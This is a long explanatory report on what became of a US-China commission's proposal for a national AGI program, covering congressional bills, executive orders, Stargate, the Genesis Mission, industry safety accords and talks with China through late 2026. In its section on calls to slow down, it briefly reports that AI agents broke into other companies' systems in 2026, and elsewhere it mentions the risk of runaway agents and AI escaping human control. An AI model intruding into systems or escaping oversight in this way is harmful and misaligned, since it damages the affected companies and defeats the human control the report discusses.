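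Under the bill, the department would also plan for artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds people in most domains and could change itself in ways that escape human control. If such a system seemed likely, officials would have to give Congress options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization".

Both the senators and the commissioners imagined the government taking a direct part in building the most powerful AI. The commissioners wanted this to get AGI sooner, while Hawley and Blumenthal raised nationalization as one way to control a dangerous system, with prevention as another option. Their bill would regulate AI and study superintelligence, but it contains no money for a federal AGI project. It had not become law by December 2026.

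### First claim on chips

The GAIN AI Act comes closest to the commission's request for a priority rating. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it. Before selling advanced AI chips to China or certain other countries, a company would have had to show that American customers could buy them. The Senate included this rule in its version of the fiscal 2026 defense act in October 2025. Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

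A DX rating could let a company in the federal program get equipment before an American hospital waiting for the same equipment. The GAIN AI Act would have put both the hospital and the AI company ahead of a Chinese buyer, without changing which of the two Americans got its chips first. The act would also have cost the government very little. It was a trade restriction that might have helped AI companies, whereas the commission wanted a national project.

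Chip exports came up again in the defense act for fiscal 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties for stricter controls in the bill, which they wanted to pass by the end of the year. A scandal at Nvidia had drawn attention to how the administration policed sales to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center firm and large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

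The regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 were also late, and the stopgap law in force that autumn provided no money for an AGI program.

### What happened to the other nine key recommendations

Several of the commission's other recommendations did much better. The table shows the main action on each by December 2026. "None known" means there is no public sign of a law or order that did what the commission asked.

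| What the commission asked for | What Congress enacted or the president ordered | When |
|---|---|---|
| End the duty exemption for online purchases under $800 | Law ending it for commercial shipments from July 2027; presidential order suspending it sooner | July and August 2025 |
| Control Chinese involvement in US biotechnology, and invest in the industry | Limits on federal business with certain foreign biotechnology companies | December 2025 |
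| Strengthen export-control enforcement | Yearly reports to Congress on licenses; a larger enforcement budget | August 2025 and January 2026 |
| Set up an office to oversee US investment in China | Law on such investments, run by the Treasury | December 2025 |
| End China's permanent normal trade relations | Study of the economic effects | Began in 2026 |
| End tax breaks for investing in blacklisted Chinese companies | None known | |
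| Restrict imports of Chinese humanoid robots and remotely controlled grid equipment | None known that covers imports generally | |
| Give the product-safety agency stronger recall powers | None known | |
| Assess how well US intelligence could detect Chinese war preparations | None known, though the work would be classified | |
| Create an AGI program with multiyear contracts and a DX rating | None; a Pentagon committee to study advanced AI | December 2025 |

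The recommendation to end the duty exemption is the clearest success. The July 2025 reconciliation law repeals the exemption for commercial shipments from every country, effective July 1, 2027. The commission had wanted the change to go beyond China. President Trump had already ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025, and he suspended it for the rest of the world on August 29.

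But the idea predated the commission's report. The House Ways and Means Committee approved a bill to deny the exemption to many Chinese goods in April 2024, seven months before the report, and the Biden administration announced plans to restrict it that September. Members of Congress also had reasons to end the exemption that were unrelated to the commission. The exemption gave Chinese online sellers an advantage over American shops, and ending it raised revenue for a law that cut taxes.

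On biotechnology, Congress did only part of what the commission asked. The commission wanted to require the Department of Health and Human Services' prior approval and continuing oversight of Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the United States. Congress instead included a version of the BIOSECURE Act in the fiscal 2026 defense act. It restricts what federal agencies and their contractors can buy from biotechnology companies that the government considers a security concern, but a private hospital can still do business with those companies using its own money.

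The House had passed an earlier version of the law by 306 votes to 81 in September 2024, two months before the commission published its report. Kuiken could still be right that the commission supplied the idea, because he may have meant its work in earlier years. A separate commission on biotechnology reported to Congress in April 2025, so at least two advisory bodies could claim some credit for the final law.

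The commission's export-control proposals had the most parts. It wanted the Commerce Department to notify Congress of certain licenses within 30 days of granting them. A law that Trump signed in August 2025, a version of which had been in the House since 2023, instead requires an annual report on license applications. The report helps Congress see patterns, but it would usually arrive too late for members to question a particular sale before the goods shipped. Congress gave the department's export-control bureau about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million. The commission had asked for more staff and better data, as had many others.

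Senators had proposed oversight of American investment in China by 2021. President Biden ordered a limited program in 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. The fiscal 2026 defense act wrote the program into law and extended it to more technologies. The commission got most of the oversight it wanted, but Congress left the program with the Treasury instead of creating a separate office.

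The passage of a commission recommendation doesn't prove that the commission influenced Congress, because its members often pick ideas that are already popular among lawmakers. A better test is whether Congress adopts a recommendation that nobody in Congress had proposed before. The AGI proposal comes close to being one, and Congress did not adopt it.

Recommendations that already had a bill could also stall in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, introduced a bill to end China's normal trade status five days before the commission recommended doing so. It still had not passed two years later. *Dumping China's Trade Perks* (2026), a summary of a federal notice, describes a study of how ending the status would affect the American economy, and says the report was due that August.

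### The 2025 report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its next report, the *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), on November 18, 2025. Nine of its ten key recommendations are public, and in those the commission does not call for an AGI program. The second recommendation is in a classified annex, and the commission says publicly only that it concerns competition with China in advanced technology. The commissioners might have repeated the AGI proposal there, but the description would fit many other subjects.

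The commission's choice of subjects may have contributed more to the change than its new members did. None of its six hearings in 2025 was mainly about AI. They covered Chinese industrial policy; China's partnerships with Russia, Iran and North Korea; Southeast Asia and the Pacific; space; energy; and trade and supply chains. Four of the twelve commissioners had left since 2024, including Helberg, but Kuiken and Sims, who had worked on the AGI proposal with him, were still there, and the vote to approve the new report was again unanimous.

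In its main public proposal on AI, the commission wanted the Commerce Department to require tracking technology on export-controlled advanced chips, so that officials could detect diversion to China. It also wanted to move from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which customers in China could use chips above a certain performance level only through the cloud. The companies renting out the chips would have to check who their customers were and report suspicious activity. A Chinese developer could still train a model on American chips, but the supplier could cut off its access. Members of Congress had already proposed chip tracking in bills introduced that May.

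The commissioners applied much of the reasoning behind the AGI proposal to quantum computers instead. They asked Congress to set a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, warning that the first country to build a quantum computer that could break common encryption might gain an irreversible advantage. For the purposes of the recommendation, they explicitly presumed that China was racing to build one and probably hiding its best work. In 2024, Kuiken had urged his colleagues to assume something similar about AI, but they did not state that assumption in the AGI proposal.

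The quantum proposal was also easier to turn into a law. It had a deadline and three areas of use (cryptography, drug discovery and materials science), so an official could check in 2030 whether quantum computers had beaten ordinary ones in those areas. That would be much easier than deciding whether an AI system surpassed the best humans at every task. The commissioners also called for a new software institute and described what it would do. They asked for "significant funding" without giving a figure, so Congress would still have had to set the budget.

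The commission also recommended multiyear purchasing again, this time for biotechnology. It asked federal agencies to make binding commitments to buy products made from biological materials, so that manufacturers would have a reliable customer. Its nine public key recommendations did not include the same request for AI data centers.

### The 2026 report

By the summer of 2026 Kuiken, now the commission's vice chair, had a different priority. In August the commission published a paper on how China collects and uses data. 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters interview, reports that he called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. He wanted Congress to study how the government could treat data as an economic asset.

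The paper argued that American AI companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was gathering data from factories, vehicles and businesses that nobody could copy from a website. If so, more chips and money would not be enough to keep the United States ahead, because its companies could lack the data they needed for robots and other machines. This argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon.

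The full report followed on November 18. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report contains 30 recommendations, ten of them key. Those it describes on AI are:

- independent security reviews and temporary permits for Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security and other sensitive uses, with more disclosure of where models come from;
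- a requirement that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China certify that the sale won't use up manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs;
- an American data initiative to coordinate how the government manages its data, with new limits on companies that sell personal information.

Radio Free Asia's article mentions no AGI program. The article is a short summary, so such a program could still be among the 30 recommendations, but an article that led with AI would probably have reported a renewed call for a Manhattan Project.

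The commission's request about chip exports resembles the GAIN AI Act. Both would put American needs ahead of Chinese customers, although the commission's request also covers memory, advanced packaging and the silicon wafers used to make chips. The commission was again supporting an idea that members of Congress had already tried to pass.

The report also gave a reason to rely on trade controls. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the commission considered the American lead in computing power still large, mainly because of American restrictions. The controls might stop working if Chinese companies could evade them, and the commission pointed out that some had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centers in other countries, including Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule that month to close this route.

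Members of Congress had meanwhile become interested in building a different kind of AI, American open-weight models. By March 2026, Luong counted more than 100,000 models developers had derived from Alibaba's open Qwen models. Two days after the commission's 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report by two House chairmen whose first group of recommendations was "Build the American Alternative". The chairmen found that American businesses were choosing Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States had nothing comparable at the price. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) had reported in September on a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

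These members wanted the United States to make an open model that small companies could download and afford. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to that task because an open model is useful in this contest only if many people have it. A lead of a few months at the frontier doesn't help if customers prefer a cheaper product.

### Why Congress did not adopt the AGI proposal

Cost partly explains why Congress did not fund the proposal. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, and Aschenbrenner thought AGI might require far more. But Congress can find large sums when enough members want to. A July 2025 law gave the Pentagon about $150 billion beyond its normal budget.

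Congress seems to have been more willing to limit Chinese companies than to pay American ones, judging by the laws that followed the commission's other recommendations. Ending the duty exemption raised money, and most of the other laws restricted what companies could buy, sell or invest in, at little cost to the government. The biotechnology recommendation called for both a restriction and large investments. Congress enacted a restriction, but in 2025 the commission was again asking for loans and other funding for the industry.

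Private investment made the AGI proposal harder to justify. When Congress subsidized chip factories in 2022, manufacturers could say they would otherwise build them abroad. AI companies were already building enormous data centers in the United States, so a senator who supported the AGI proposal would have had to explain why taxpayers should help some of the world's richest companies do it. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop the company's borrowing, and the reaction was so bad that she withdrew the remark within a day.

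The political risk grew after that. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't show that all of these voters were hostile to AI, but members of Congress would have found it hard to vote quietly for data center subsidies. This later risk can't explain why nothing happened in early 2025, when the issue was less prominent.

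The best explanation for why no bill appeared is that the recommendation didn't include a program design. To write a bill, a member would have had to choose an agency, a budget, an owner for the AGI and a test for success, with no guidance from the commission. The Congressional Budget Office can't estimate the cost of a program whose size nobody has decided. The choice of agency would also have determined which committees were in charge. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI in November 2026 to protect their own authority, and control of an AGI program would have been worth much more to them.

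Even a well-drafted AGI bill might have had trouble getting money on the scale the commission had in mind. Manchin and Murkowski's bill was well designed and sought $12 billion over five years, but Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million in 2025, little more than 1 percent of that amount. The comparison is rough because the two sums were for somewhat different work. The commission's vagueness also made the proposal hard to introduce, and private spending gave members little reason to work out the details themselves.

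Executive action came too late to explain Congress's response in the first year. President Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a program for using AI in scientific research, on November 24, 2025, a year and five days after the commission's report. Executive action also doesn't always stop Congress from legislating. Congress wrote Biden's rules on investment in China into law after they had taken effect. In 2026, however, a member who wanted a national AI project could point to an existing one and leave its design to the president, as Kuiken had suggested.

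## What the executive branch did without a new law

A president can carry out part of the AGI proposal without Congress. He can set goals for agencies, lease federal land, direct money already appropriated and put one official in charge. His secretary of defense can assign a DX rating. Kuiken had told Axios that the commission left the choice of contracts to the executive branch, so the administration controlled much of the proposal. The Trump administration did a great deal to speed up AI development after January 2025, but it did not start a program to acquire AGI.

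### Stargate

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. They announced Stargate, a company that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centers for OpenAI. The first investors were those three companies and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. The federal government put in no money. Trump offered to help with electricity and permits, using emergency declarations if necessary.

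OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says the partners looked forward to developing AI "and in particular AGI". This aim is closer to the commission's goal than anything in the administration's main AI orders. But private companies would own the data centers and any AGI developed in them, and they had started without federal help. Builders had been working on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, since 2024.

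Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, said at the time that the partners didn't have the money. In September 2025 the partners named five more American sites and said they planned to invest more than $400 billion over the next three years. Both figures are for planned investment, so they don't show how much the partners had spent. Stargate served the goal of racing to AGI, and the president mainly lent it his support.

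### Data centers on federal land

A week before Stargate was announced, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites to companies that would build AI data centers at their own expense. Trump replaced this order with his own on July 23, 2025, one of three he signed that day. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes the three as meant to promote exports of American AI, keep ideological bias out of government systems and build data infrastructure faster.

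The data-center order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI, along with the power lines, chips and other equipment they depend on. Agencies must shorten environmental reviews and offer suitable land. The Commerce Department must set up financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and "offtake agreements", in which a buyer promises to purchase what a project will produce.

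An offtake agreement for computing capacity could serve the same purpose as the multiyear contracts the commission recommended, but the order provides no money or new contracting authority.

The Department of Energy chose four sites for data centers the next day: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the global race for AI "the next Manhattan Project" that April, when the department published a longer list of candidates. For the original Manhattan Project, the Army took the land at Oak Ridge in 1942 and the government paid for the plants, whereas under the new policy companies lease the land and pay for their own buildings.

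### The AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI plan for sustaining American dominance. According to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee (2025), the same order revoked or revised Biden-era requirements on AI developers. In July 2025, the White House published the AI Action Plan, which contains more than 90 recommendations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which summarizes a later memorandum, groups them under faster innovation, American AI infrastructure and international diplomacy.

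The plan treats AI as a race but does not make AGI the goal. According to Transformer, it seeks dominance by getting other countries to widely adopt American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Officials who believed that had no reason to start a crash program to build it. The plan also encourages open-weight models, which Chinese developers can download, so it would fit poorly with a secret national project.

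Under one recommendation, the Pentagon would sign agreements with cloud companies that gave it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. Like the DX rating the commission requested, these agreements would give a buyer priority, but the buyer would be the military rather than AI companies.

The plan is mostly about racing, but it also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks. It doesn't make either one a condition for speeding up AI development.

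### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the program officials have most openly compared to the Manhattan Project. Trump created it on November 24, 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It adds that the wartime project was the basis for the Department of Energy and its laboratories, which would run the new one. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration also compared the mission's scale to that of the Apollo program.

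The program aims to speed up scientific research. The Department of Energy would combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data, train models for particular fields and connect them to laboratories where robots can run experiments. The energy secretary had to list at least 20 problems for the program to work on, in areas such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

Success would mean something different for Genesis than for a program to acquire AGI. A Genesis model that helped physicists design a better fusion reactor but could do nothing else would have succeeded, whereas the commission wanted a system that could do every kind of mental work. The aims overlap a little, since the order also promises faster AI development in general and some of the tools could be useful to companies building AGI. But the order does not mention AGI.

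The order also contains no budget and makes the work depend on funding from Congress. In December 2025 the department announced a little over $320 million for AI in science. That is about 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, so the effort resembles that project more in rhetoric than in funding.

Genesis settles several things the commission left open. The energy secretary must carry it out, report on its progress every year, and write rules for who owns and can license the inventions. The president's science adviser leads it across the government. A member of Congress who wanted to turn the AGI proposal into a bill could copy much of this structure, but not Genesis's goal.

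### What Helberg did at the State Department

Helberg became under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment in October 2025. His main project has been Pax Silica, a group of countries he brought together that December to secure the supplies AI needs, from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to join, and India signed in February 2026.

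Pax Silica could partly make up for the DX rating's lack of legal force abroad. The Korean government, for example, might help if a shortage of memory chips threatened American AI companies. But the declaration its members signed is not binding and doesn't require anyone to fill American orders first. It also has no AGI goal. Helberg was still trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, but through trade and diplomacy, which are within an under secretary of state's powers.

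### Contracts with AI companies

The Pentagon came closer than any other agency to the contracts Kuiken had in mind. In July 2025 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to try out advanced models in military work. These ran for only a year or two. By May 2026, according to the White House, the Pentagon had agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

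In June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In it, he promises faster purchasing and "a decisive and enduring" American advantage in AI. Agencies are to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, build high-security computing facilities for future systems and keep a reserve of outside experts.

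The memorandum is also meant to give the government more control over the AI it uses. Agencies must now ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on without prior approval. Suppliers would still have to accept this condition.

Even then, the government would only be a customer. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), writes in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own. Under its agreements, the Pentagon pays to use models that companies have already built for other customers, not for anyone to reach AGI.

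### Early access to new models

In another order that June, Trump asked officials to design a way for the government to examine powerful models before their release. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

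The order serves both racing and oversight. Officials see a dangerous model early and can use it to find and repair weaknesses in American networks before an enemy exploits them. But developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this system to create a mandatory license for new models. An official who found something alarming during those 30 days therefore could not use the system to block the release.

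### Calls to slow down

By September 2026, some of the companies the commission had wanted to fund were asking for slower AI development. On September 12, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on how fast to develop AI, and cooperation between countries.

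Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Musk posted "Dario is right". In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

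These statements deserve some caution, because letting evaluators in does not by itself slow development, and the companies did not agree on a limit to their pace. A leading company could also benefit if its competitors slowed down. Even so, the commissioners had assumed that the companies should go faster, and two years later the heads of at least three companies had publicly endorsed going more carefully.

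Trump rejected the idea. Axios reported in mid-September that he considered a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" the only guardrail AI needed. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance made a milder version of this argument, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

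### The White House accord

On the day he made that vow, September 29, Trump also signed a safety agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

- monitor what its models can do, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
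- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for getting problems fixed.

The accord is about oversight, and its outside auditors resemble Amodei's first step, but the companies would largely oversee themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's. The accord also doesn't address the pace of development, the subject of Amodei's essay.

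Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable and that several other executives at the meeting did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Both companies run large data centers for AI. The signers agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, which could later become law.

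### What "Super Intelligence" means

Despite the accord's name, the government had not adopted the commission's goal or a more ambitious one. In another order signed that day, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. It therefore includes programs that are not AGI, such as one that recommends films.

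Trump disliked the word "artificial" and told the United Nations that it made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times also links the name change to AI's unpopularity, citing a poll in which 73 percent of respondents said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition. A stricter definition could eventually turn the slogan into a technical goal, but Congress would have to pass it.

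### Clayton's task force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

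Clayton's group comes closest to central direction of AI policy, but it is far from a Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves commanded the wartime program's sites and spent its money, whereas Clayton's group coordinates agencies that keep their own budgets. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the group will not function as an AI research laboratory. Its first job is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them. The report is due after 120 days, at the beginning of February 2027, within days of the Pentagon's own study of advanced AI for Congress.

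Clayton is supposed to help the US race ahead in AI and also oversee the technology. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that his group will review how companies and agencies report AI breaches and hacks, and look for ways to respond better under existing law. But he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", very close to Kuiken's 2025 argument. Because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, he is unusually well placed to find out whether China is trying to build AGI, and his report would be a natural place to present what he finds.

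Attorney General Todd Blanche then created a Justice Department task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating cases against foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI, and advising on rules that would support innovation without heavy regulation. The task force is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

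This oversight mainly targets people who steal or abuse AI, though the companies could also come under some pressure. Stephen Weiss, one of the officials running the task force, said the department would push them to maintain internal safeguards over how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Congress may provide a stronger check. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected that November will investigate the AI companies' conduct over the previous two years.

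### Talks with China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, their governments agreed to talk regularly about AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The United States announced this on September 25 as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

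The dialogue is a form of oversight, and Trump agreed to it at almost the same time as he refused to slow AI development. The two positions are compatible. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. An incident channel could keep either country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, even if neither slows down.

It would work only if someone answered, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement to talk about AI is therefore a modest achievement until the two governments have used it in a real incident. The agreement still fits poorly with the commission's approach, which treated AGI purely as a contest and did not ask for talks with China about it.

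### The proposal's elements compared with federal action

The table covers public actions by the executive branch. "Partly adopted" means officials did something similar for AI in general but not for a program to acquire AGI.

| Element of the AGI proposal | Result | Document that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated goal of acquiring AGI | Not adopted | The September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence", which uses the existing definition of AI |
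| Public money | Partly adopted | The Genesis Mission order, which covers AI for science and depends on appropriations |
| Contracts with leading AI companies | Partly adopted | The White House fact sheet of June 2026, which lists agreements with eight companies |
| Broad multiyear contracting authority | Not adopted | The July 2025 data-center order, which suggests purchase agreements but gives no new authority |
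| DX rating for AI supplies | Not adopted | The AI Action Plan, which instead seeks emergency access to computing for the military |
| Central direction | Partly adopted | Trump's announcement of the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates agencies but runs no AGI program |

The similarity between these actions and the commission's recommendation is not evidence that the commission caused them. Several have origins that predate its report. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. The Department of Energy proposed a large program of AI for science in July 2024, the same month that the draft order by Trump's allies became public. The energy secretary could also have made the Manhattan Project comparison without the commission, since the department grew out of that project.

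The commission could still have had some influence. Its members presented the report to administration officials in early 2025, and Helberg then joined the administration. But the orders on Genesis, early access to models and "Super Intelligence" do not mention the commission, and no official has publicly credited it with any of them. Showing that influence would require a draft, a memo or a participant's account that connects the commission's proposal to a particular decision.
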